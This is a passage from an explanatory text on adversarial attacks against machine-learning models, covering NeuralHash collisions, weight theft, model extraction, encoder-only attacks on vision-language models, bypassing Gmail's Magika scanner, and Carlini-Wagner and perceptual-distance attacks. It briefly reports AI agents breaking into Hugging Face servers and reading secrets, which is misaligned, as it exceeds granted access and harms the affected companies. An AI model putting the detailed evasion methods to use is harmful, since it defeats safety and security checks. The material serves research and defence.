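where s_i is +1 if the target code has a 1 in position i, and −1 if it has a 0. A bit that already matches adds nothing. If the target bit is 1 and y_i is −0.3, the term is 0.3, and the gradient shows how to change the pixels to bring y_i up to zero. The loss reaches zero when no bit is on the wrong side.

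Struppek and colleagues used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret database. For each of 10,000 other images, they picked the dog code that differed from the image's own code in the fewest bits, which made the task easier than matching one particular code. They then ran the attack with a penalty for visible changes. The attack produced a collision for 90.81% of the images, after about 1,190 steps on average. Most of the altered images contained patches of colour, some conspicuous.

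Apple replied that Ygvar had extracted a generic version and that the final one would be different. The cryptographer Matthew Green told reporters he expected collisions to exist in the final version too. Apple also pointed out that an account would need 30 matches before a second, private algorithm on Apple's servers, and then human reviewers, would check the images.

Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post written at the time, describes two attacks. In the first, an attacker alters an illegal image so that its code no longer matches the database. This requires only NeuralHash itself, although anyone trying to avoid detection could more easily turn off iCloud photo uploads. In the second, an attacker tries to frame someone by sending them innocent-looking images whose codes match the database. This requires both NeuralHash and a code from the database,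 which the attacker could compute from one of the illegal images, and the forged images would still have to get past the second algorithm and the reviewers. The post concludes that the extraction changed little, because both attacks were already obvious and Apple had some countermeasures, though imperfect ones. Keeping the algorithm secret would have made the first attack harder but undercut Apple's promise that outside researchers could verify how NeuralHash behaved.

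Ygvar also noted that the rebuilt version sometimes produced a code that differed from an iPhone's by a few bits, because small rounding errors build up over more than 200 layers and vary with the hardware. An attacker can allow for this by pushing each y_i some distance past zero. Struppek and colleagues included a setting for this in their loss but left it at zero in the experiment.

Publishing the weights also affected what researchers studied. According to *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022), work on gradient attacks against NeuralHash was fairly well developed, but researchers still understood too little about its behaviour to build strong black-box attacks.

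### Theft, leaks and insiders

The weights of a closed model sit on the developer's servers, so an outsider would have to break in or find someone who will pass them on. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, covers how to prevent the theft of the most advanced models. A leak is hard to reverse. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* quotes a US government warning that anyone who obtains stolen weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the world at once.

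In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. An intruder with comparable access to a server that stores a model's weights could probably copy them.

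A thief who steals only the weights still needs the architecture, the preprocessing and enough hardware to run the model. The copy also goes out of date when the developer releases a new version, but perturbations computed on the old version may still work on the new one.

An insider may already have all of this, and often the training data too, which is the fullest form of white-box access. An engineer who can run the model at work could also compute an adversarial image there and leave with the image instead of the weights. The image is much smaller and looks like an ordinary file, so monitoring for large data transfers would not catch it.

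### Imitating a model through queries

Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers can use those answers to train a model of their own. Researchers call this model stealing or model extraction, although the attacker usually doesn't get the original weights. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. Typically, the attacker collects images, has the target model label them, and trains a substitute on the labelled images.

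Oliynyk and colleagues describe three common measures of success. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly. Fidelity is the share that it labels the same way as the target, even when the target is wrong. Transferability is how often adversarial examples made for the substitute also fool the target. An attacker who wants a free copy of a commercial product cares about accuracy, while one who wants adversarial examples cares about transferability. Scoring high on one measure does not guarantee scoring high on another.

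A substitute can match the target's scores on every natural photograph and still have a different gradient. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x_1 and x_2, are equal in every natural photograph. The target computes the score 3x_1 − x_2, and the substitute has learned x_1 + x_2. Both scores equal 2x_1 on natural photographs, so fidelity is perfect, and queries on those photographs alone can't reveal that the models differ. But the target's input gradient is (3, −1) and the substitute's is (1, 1). If each pixel can change by up to ε, an attacker who uses the substitute will raise both pixels, which raises the target's score by 2ε. An attacker with the real weights would raise x_1 and lower x_2, which raises the score by 4ε.

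An attacker learns more from class probabilities than from a label alone. Some services reveal still more by returning a map of the image regions that most influenced the decision. They compute this map from gradients, but usually with respect to one of the model's last layers, so it doesn't give the attacker the input gradient directly.

Attackers can recover exact properties of a model, including its weights, but they generally need more than ordinary queries. Oliynyk and colleagues mention attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs the model, or that observe timing and memory-cache behaviour. An attacker using these methods needs to be near the hardware or share it.

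For large language models, too, imitation is the more common concern. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction that let them move reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, from one model to another. This could make it cheaper to train a rival on the traces. The rival might become similarly capable, but it would have its own weights and gradients.

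### Attacking through one component

Many AI products combine several models, and an attacker may have the weights of only one. Suppose the first component turns an image x into a list of numbers h, called an embedding, and the rest of the system turns h into an answer. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∂L/∂x = (∂h/∂x)ᵀ ∂L/∂h

An attacker who has only the first component can compute ∂h/∂x, so they know how to move the embedding in any direction, but without ∂L/∂h they don't know which direction produces the answer they want. Instead, they can run a second image through the component and use its embedding as the target. If the two embeddings became identical, the rest of the system couldn't distinguish the images, whatever its weights were.

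*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) applies this to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models contain a vision encoder, which produces the embedding, and a much larger language model, which writes the answer. The attack uses only the encoder. The targeted version alters an image over 50 gradient steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its embedding and that of a target image. The untargeted version pushes the embedding as far as it can from that of the original image.

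Zini and colleagues tested four open models on 1,000 randomly paired images and used a separate language model to judge whether the resulting descriptions matched. The budget ε is measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
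| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The highest targeted rate was 47.1%, for Granite at ε = 0.10. Random pairing makes the targeted task hard, because the attack may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. The untargeted rates may be somewhat generous, because a new description could count as a success if it only emphasised a different object in the picture. The larger budgets also allow conspicuous changes, since 0.20 is about 51 levels out of 255 and Kurakin and colleagues found that changes of 32 were easy to see. Phi's resistance to the targeted attack is unexplained, but it suggests that moving an embedding closer to a target doesn't always change the description to match.

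An attack through the encoder alone needs far less computing power than one through the whole model. Zini and colleagues measured this for Qwen and Granite on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Using only the encoder reduced memory use from roughly 36 GB to 12 GB. On Qwen, an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, while the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds. The saving should be greater for larger language models, because the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder, which makes up only 0.9% of that model.

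Because developers reuse encoders in this way, a closed product can be partly white-box. If a company connects a public encoder to a private language model, an attacker can compute exact gradients for the part that processes the image. Jain and colleagues say that an encoder trained for one purpose carries its weaknesses into any larger model that contains it. The attacker must identify the encoder, and if the company has trained it further, the public version is only a substitute. Zini and colleagues did not test closed products, and they leave transfer between different architectures to future work.

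### A public component in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested a closed product, Gmail's malware scanning, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so a small neural network called Magika helps to identify each file's type, and a PDF, for example, goes to the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights. The scanners were private, but an attacker who made Magika misidentify a file could have it sent to the wrong scanner.

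Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues adapted greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping attack on language models, to replace bytes. When the file didn't have to still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of files. They then restricted the changes to bytes that a program ignores, such as comments in a PDF. On seven common file types, 13 bytes were enough for 90% success, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

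These rates are for Magika alone. To get malware through Gmail, Nasr and colleagues, working with Google's permission, started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They also had to fool older file-type checks and remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled. This single demonstration shows that attackers can use a public component to get past a private system, though some recipients would hesitate to open a file with no extension.

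One defense was to give Gmail a private version of Magika, retrained from a different random start. This reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers could regain most of that success by training several substitute models. Training on adversarial examples helped only against small changes, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% or lower.

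The defence that worked best scrambles the bytes before the model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key, so that changing one byte also alters others near it in a way the attacker can't predict. Nasr and colleagues tested it against an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys. They report that even a well-resourced attacker would have to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since large random changes also cause errors. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail.

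The defence works by taking away the attacker's white-box access, so someone who obtained both the key and the private weights could still succeed. The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and an attacker can often change a thousand of them if necessary.

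## Optimising an attack with a penalty on visual difference

Projected gradient descent searches within a limit that the attacker sets in advance. Someone who wants an altered stop sign to pass unnoticed may have no particular limit in mind. They want the least visible change that makes the classifier answer "speed limit", and they learn how large it is only when they find it. As an optimisation problem, this is:

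minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here D measures how different two images look, C(x + δ) is the classifier's output and t is the target class. Most researchers use the Euclidean length of δ for D, although it matches human perception only roughly.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

The constraint on the classifier's answer is difficult to handle because it gives no useful gradient. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that projection doesn't help either. A budget limits only the perturbation δ, so an attacker who exceeds it can clip δ. No such simple operation moves an image to the nearest point that the model labels "speed limit", because finding that point is the original problem.

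The usual solution is to drop the constraint and add a penalty that is large while the attack is failing. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 by minimising

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

where the loss is low when the model assigns the image to the target class. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that can keep each pixel in its valid range, and repeated the search with different values of c. They note that this would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), but for neural networks it is only an approximation.

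Carlini and Wagner wrote the problem in the form that most later papers follow:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

The function f must be zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds. The constant c sets how much visible change the attacker will accept to reduce f.

Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by c, while Carlini and Wagner multiply the attack term by it, so a large c has opposite effects in the two papers. Some later papers also weight the distance, including *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) and *IWA* (2021), which mentions that Carlini and Wagner do the reverse. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) puts the constant on the distance even when presenting Carlini and Wagner's attack. Szegedy and colleagues describe searching for the minimum c that produces the target label, but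 this is probably a slip, because a small c on the distance penalises visible change only weakly. The least visible attack needs the largest c that still works. From here on, c multiplies the attack term.

### A worked example

Take an image with two pixels and a linear classifier, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The attack succeeds when w·δ reaches 1, where w = (0.6, 0.8). Since w has length 1, the shortest perturbation that works is w itself. The attacker minimises

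‖δ‖² + c · max(0, 1 − w·δ)

While the attack is failing, the gradient is 2δ − cw, which is zero at δ = (c/2)w.

| c | Best δ | Length of δ | w·δ | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Stops halfway and fails |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Just succeeds |
| 20 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same as for c = 2 |

At c = 1, the objective is 1 for a successful attack, but stopping halfway gives 0.75, with 0.25 from the distance and 0.5 from the penalty. At c = 2, the minimum reaches the boundary. A larger c doesn't move it further, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and extra distance only increases the objective.

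A larger c makes the minimum harder to reach by gradient descent. With c = 20 and a step size of 0.1, the first step goes to 2w, twice as far as necessary. The next few steps shrink δ until it falls just short of the boundary, and then the term weighted by c pushes it out to about 2.7w. The search keeps oscillating like this. With c = 2.2 and the same step size, δ never goes beyond 1.02w.

In this example every step lies along the same line, so the attacker could keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds. This is less reliable on a real network, where Carlini and Wagner found that a large c often makes the first steps follow whatever direction reduces f most easily, almost regardless of distance, so that the search converges on an unnecessarily large perturbation.

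The right weight also differs from image to image. If the attack has to raise a linear score by m, and the gradient of the score has length g, the shortest perturbation has length m/g and the smallest weight c that works is 2m/g². Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on handwritten digits and found that the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Attacks on models trained on adversarial examples often needed higher weights.

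### Carlini and Wagner's algorithm

For f, Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap described earlier, with one added setting, κ:

f = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

With κ = 0, this is zero once the score for "speed limit" reaches the score for "stop". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the search then has only the distance left to minimise. With κ = 5, the search continues until the score for "speed limit" is 5 higher. This requires a larger perturbation, but the result is more likely to fool other models.

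**Choosing c.** The attacker uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps per attack. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value. Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so most of the remaining steps were a precaution. The smallest successful c isn't always the best one, but its perturbation was within 5% of the best weight's result in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

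**Keeping pixels valid.** Clipping after each step can confuse optimisers such as Adam, which carry information over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective creates a different problem, because a pixel that has gone far past its maximum has zero slope and can get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable u_i for each pixel value and set

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(u_i) + 1)

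The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever value u_i takes. In practice, using tanh made little difference compared with clipping after each step. With the logit loss and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

The search stops just past the boundary, so rounding the pixel values can easily undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore follow rounding with the pixel-by-pixel repair described earlier. Their reported success rates are for the rounded images.

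The method must be modified if D is the largest change to any pixel value. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty applies only to the first, so the next step may reduce it while the second grows to 0.51, and the two can keep alternating as the largest change. Carlini and Wagner instead set a threshold and penalise every change above it by the excess. Whenever all the changes are below the threshold, they lower it by 10% and continue.

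Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks. One of the best earlier attacks was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On ImageNet, DeepFool needed an average Euclidean distance of 0.91 to cause any error, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.32. At the image size used, 0.32 is equivalent to changing about one pixel value in forty by a single level out of 255. Their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones but never took more than a few minutes per image.

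### Comparing seven losses

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on 1,000 attacks against a digit classifier. These are the results with the tanh method, where the averages include only successful attacks:

| Loss | Success, random target | Average distance | Success, hardest target | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
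| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The printed formula for the fifth loss takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so its exact form is uncertain.

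The average distances include only successful attacks, so they are misleading without the success rates. For the hardest target, minimising the gap between probabilities gave an average distance less than half that from minimising the gap between logits, but it succeeded on only 18% of digits, presumably the easy ones.

Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst losses. The difference is clearest for the easiest targets with clipping inside the objective, where the shortfall loss and the logit gap both always succeeded, at average distances of 6.52 and 2.18 respectively. Only the three losses based directly on probabilities often failed. Cross-entropy always succeeded, and with the tanh method its distances were 25% to 29% larger than the logit gap's, so the table doesn't support the paper's description of cross-entropy as the worst loss.

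Their explanation is that no single c suits the whole search. The target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. They measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. For the search to make any progress at the start, c has to be very large, and it averaged a million for the shortfall loss. Once the image has changed a little, the slope is far steeper, and the same c makes the distance term almost irrelevant.

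They also apply this argument to cross-entropy, but whether it fits depends on which label the loss uses. When a classifier is confident, −log p is nearly flat for the correct class but not for the target class. In the stop-sign photograph, the slope of the target-class loss with respect to the "speed limit" logit starts at −0.98. However, this loss stays above zero after the attack succeeds, so the search keeps allowing more visible change to increase confidence. Rony and colleagues add that cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it can outweigh the distance term.

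### Penalty or fixed budget

An attack with a penalty estimates the smallest change that fools the model on a given image, while an attack with a fixed budget, such as projected gradient descent, estimates how much damage is possible within a given limit. The fixed-budget problem is easier because the attacker can enforce the limit by clipping and doesn't have to search for a penalty weight.

The search for c is slow. When Rony and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, it took over 35 hours on one graphics processor, with an average distance of 0.47. Rony's group developed an alternative that took under 10 minutes and averaged 0.38, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. It looks for the smallest change by projection, rescaling δ to a set length after each gradient step. It reduces that length by 5% if the current image fools the model and increases it by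 5% otherwise, so the search closes in on the boundary without a penalty weight. Carlini and Wagner's attack still found slightly smaller perturbations on handwritten digits.

Other papers have developed both approaches further. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) also adjusts the limit during the search, and works with several measures of distance. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) keeps the penalty but updates its weight, c, during the search, which avoids restarting for each new value.

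In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack did not reach the top five for any distance measure, and the version that limits the largest change was among the worst. The cap put the attack at a disadvantage because it was designed to run for tens of thousands of steps, but the results do show that it is a poor choice when computation is limited. Some fixed-budget attacks were among the best at finding small perturbations when Cinà and colleagues reran them with different budgets to find the smallest that worked. Results also depended on the software. One attack scored 91% of the best possible result in its original code and 26% in a popular library, mainly because the library used a different default number of restarts.

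An average minimum distance hides how much that distance varies between images, and a success rate at one budget doesn't show how the attack performs at others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended classifiers of small colour photographs at a range of Euclidean budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. The top model at the standard budget might therefore be the wrong choice against an attacker who can change images slightly more.

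### Reading the distance found

If an attack fools the model with a perturbation of length 0.8, the smallest perturbation that works has length 0.8 or less. The length found is an upper bound on the minimum, and a better search can only lower that bound.

It can be hard to tell how close the bound is to the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a verification program to prove that no closer adversarial example existed. They attacked ten images with nine targets each. When D was the largest change to any pixel, the program finished 38 of the 90 cases, and the true minimum was on average about 12% below the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack had found. In many cases it was 30% or 40% below, because gradient descent had settled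 in a local minimum. Starting from random nearby points did not help much. Verification was too slow for networks with more than a few hundred units, so these figures may not hold for larger models.

A failed search is even weaker evidence, because a different loss might have succeeded. In the comparison of losses, attacks using the gap between probabilities failed to reach the hardest target on 82% of digits, while attacks using the logit gap succeeded on every digit with the same model and optimisation method. Carlini and Wagner also used the logit gap to break defensive distillation, a training method that had stopped earlier attacks by making their gradients vanish.

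When the attacker has no limit on distance, we learn almost nothing about the model from a failed attack. The attacker could always replace the stop sign with a photograph of a speed-limit sign, so some δ is certain to work, and a search that doesn't find one has gone wrong. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend, in their 2019 advice on evaluation, that researchers using unbounded attacks report the distance and not the success rate. Showing that a model is safe up to some distance requires a proof, and such proofs usually cover only the images tested.

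Because more searching can only lower the estimate of a model's robustness, an evaluator can sometimes reject a defence early. In an example from Scionis and colleagues, one model already looked weaker at every budget after 4,000 passes per image than another did after 12,000. The same reasoning can't show that a defence is strong. They also warn that their attacks all use gradients, so the results may overrate a model whose gradients are obscured.

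### Which curves to report

An evaluator should run a penalty attack over a wide range of values for the weight c, because a single value gives a poor picture of the attack. They should report the success rate and the typical distance for each value. Carlini and Wagner did something similar on handwritten digits, with weights from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded with weights below 0.1 and always succeeded with weights above 1, though these higher weights produced larger perturbations than necessary. If the success rate levels off below 100% even at high weights, the evaluator should suspect a problem with the loss or the optimiser before concluding that the model is robust.

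This curve is useful for checking the attack but not for comparing models. Suppose three images need perturbations of length 0.5, 1 and 2, and the linear score from the worked example has a gradient of length 1 for each. The attack succeeds on them at c = 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Multiplying all the model's logits by 10 leaves every label and minimum distance the same, but it lowers the values of c needed to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the model can look ten times easier to attack.

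To compare models, the evaluator can take the smallest successful distance for each image across all weights, and plot the share of images at or below each distance. This curve gives the success rate at every budget, so the evaluator can plot it alongside results from projected gradient descent. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, argue that such a curve is more complete than a test at one budget. Carlini and colleagues advise extending it until the attack succeeds on every image. Failures should stay in the calculation; Rony and colleagues, for example, count a failed attack as the distance from the original to a plain grey image when they compute the median. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* adds a curve of success against the number of steps, which can show whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.

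Curves are also a fairer way to compare attacks. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) took an attack that limits the total change to an image and also capped the change to each pixel value at 4 levels out of 255. The cap lowered the attack's success rate on ImageNet from 89.4% to 85.5%, but it reduced the median visual difference, as scored by a learned measure, by about 68%. Comparing success rates alone would rank the capped attack lower, though an attacker trying to avoid notice would probably prefer it. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks meant to work on other models. A weak attack can be less visible than a strong one at the same budget, but the strong attack may reach the same success rate with a smaller budget and be harder to see.

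## Measuring how visible a change is

A visual-difference penalty works only as well as its distance measures what people notice. The size of δ is quick to compute and has a simple gradient, but people don't compare pictures one pixel at a time. An attacker who uses a poor distance may avoid unnoticeable changes and make obvious ones. Researchers who rely on the same distance may wrongly call the attack invisible.

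### Three pixel distances

Researchers mostly use three distances:

- L0 is the number of values that changed.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(Σ δ_i²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, which is what the budget ε usually limits.

Suppose a greyscale picture of 10 × 10 pixels shows vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately dark (0.2) and light (0.8). Here are three ways to change it:

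| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.06 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Turn one dark pixel light | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Move the whole pattern one pixel to the right | 100 | 6 | 0.6 |

The first two changes have the same L2 distance, but one slightly brightens the whole image and the other adds a spot that breaks a stripe. The shift is ten times larger in L2, yet a viewer would still see the same striped picture.

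Real photographs can also look almost unchanged when their pixel values have changed a great deal. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small photographs that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly, which made a classifier label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. People would hardly notice the difference, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each had changed, some by 0.87 or more on a scale of 0 to 1. The L2 distance was at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4. A defence that covers only small pixel distances does not protect against such images.

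A change can also be obvious when the measured distance is small. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) point out that attacks on a single pixel usually leave a visible mark. In the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of different handwritten digits in a standard collection. A 3 and a 7 differed in only 63 of 784 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2. By both measures, a noisy copy of a digit can be further from the original than a different digit is. Goodfellow used this to argue for L∞, because the pairs of different digits were nearly as far apart as possible by that measure.

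### Testing the distances on people

Sharif and colleagues tested all three distances on 399 people. Each person saw one of three sets of pictures and chose the best of ten labels for each picture. One set was unaltered, and another contained ordinary adversarial examples. The third contained pictures that were about as far from the originals as the adversarial examples but were designed to mislead people as well as the network. For the L0 test, one of the researchers made these by hand in a photo editor.

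| Limit on the change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, ordinary attack | Correct, designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, between 4% and 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (small photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (small photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, so a small L0 distance doesn't guarantee that two pictures look alike. Sharif and colleagues stress that published adversarial examples may still be invisible, because an attack designed only to fool the network doesn't search for changes that mislead people. Two of their limits were generous. Their L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, about three times the common limit of 8, and they chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no published one.

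*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that examines each image at several resolutions. Even within the common budget of 8, the successful perturbations fairly often changed what people saw in the picture as well as the classifier's answer. This finding seems to come from inspecting examples, not from a controlled study. If it holds more widely, some of the errors that benchmarks count against a model are answers a person might also give. Researchers also don't agree that a change of 8 is hard to see. In the survey of 330 people reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), the instructions used an image with that budget as the example of a highly perturbed picture.

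### Colour and structure

One improvement is to measure colour differences in units closer to human vision. The LAB colour space describes each colour by its lightness (L), its position between green and red (a), and its position between blue and yellow (b). Its designers chose the scales so that equal distances would look about equally different. The basic LAB distance between two colours is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

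If a mid-grey pixel has all three colour values at 128, raising green by 20 gives a ΔE of about 15, while raising blue by 20 gives about 12. The green change alters lightness by 5.7 and the blue change by only 0.6, because green light contributes much more to perceived brightness. An attacker who penalises ΔE will therefore put more of the change into blue. ΔE still compares images pixel by pixel, so it handles a one-pixel shift of the whole image no better than L2 does.

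Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For each pair of windows it computes

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C_1)(2σ_xy + C_2) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C_1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C_2)]

where μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness of each window, σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances, σ_xy is the covariance, and C_1 and C_2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and an attacker can use 1 − SSIM as a penalty.

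SSIM gives the brightened stripes about 0.99, which is sensible. But it gives the shifted stripes about −1, the lowest possible score, because every dark pixel now lines up with a light one. On the slightly rotated and shifted horse, Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36. They also found high scores for pictures that plainly differ. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those photographs scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. In another pair, someone had swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the two images scored 0.95.

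### Comparing a network's activations

Image classifiers compute features such as edges, textures and shapes on the way to a label. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, used these to define learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). The idea is to run both images through the same network and compare the activations at several layers:

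d(x, x_0) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_hw − ŷ^l_0hw) ‖²

Layer l produces a grid of H_l × W_l positions, with a list of activations at each position (h, w). The calculation goes as follows:

1. Rescale each list to length 1, which gives ŷ^l_hw for one image and ŷ^l_0hw for the other.
2. Subtract one list from the other, and multiply each entry by a weight from w_l (the symbol ⊙ means entry by entry).
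3. Square the length of the result, average over all positions in the layer, and add up the layers.

To test the measure, Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a small image patch and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. People often disagree, so a typical person would match the others' answers only 73.9% of the time. The older measures, L2 and SSIM, matched them 63.2% and 63.1% of the time. Activations from three standard classifiers, with every weight set to 1, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. Learning the weights from human judgements gave a small further gain. Retraining the whole network on those judgements did worse than learning only the weights when tested on the output of real image-processing software.

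LPIPS can distinguish between attacks that meet the same pixel limit. In *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, Li and Chen (2020) altered a photograph of an Italian greyhound in two ways so that a classifier labelled it a whippet. Both versions stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.05. An existing attack gave an SSIM of 0.718 and an LPIPS distance of 0.204, while their own attack, which penalises visual difference, gave 0.920 and 0.078.

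### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks around LPIPS. They set all its learned weights to 1 and took the square root of the total, so the distance between an original image x and an altered image x̃ is the Euclidean length of φ(x̃) − φ(x), where φ lists all the rescaled activations.

An attacker can't enforce a limit on this distance by clipping pixels. One of the two attacks follows the pattern of projected gradient descent, but it has to solve a small optimisation problem to find each step and can only approximate the projection. The other, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty:

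maximise [max_{i≠y} z_i(x̃) − z_y(x̃)] − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖ − ε)

The part in square brackets is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so the attack succeeds when this difference is above zero. The penalty is zero up to a distance of ε, then grows linearly. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, the penalty is zero at distances of 0.3 and 0.5, and 2 at a distance of 0.7. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore improves the objective only if it raises the logit difference by more than 2.

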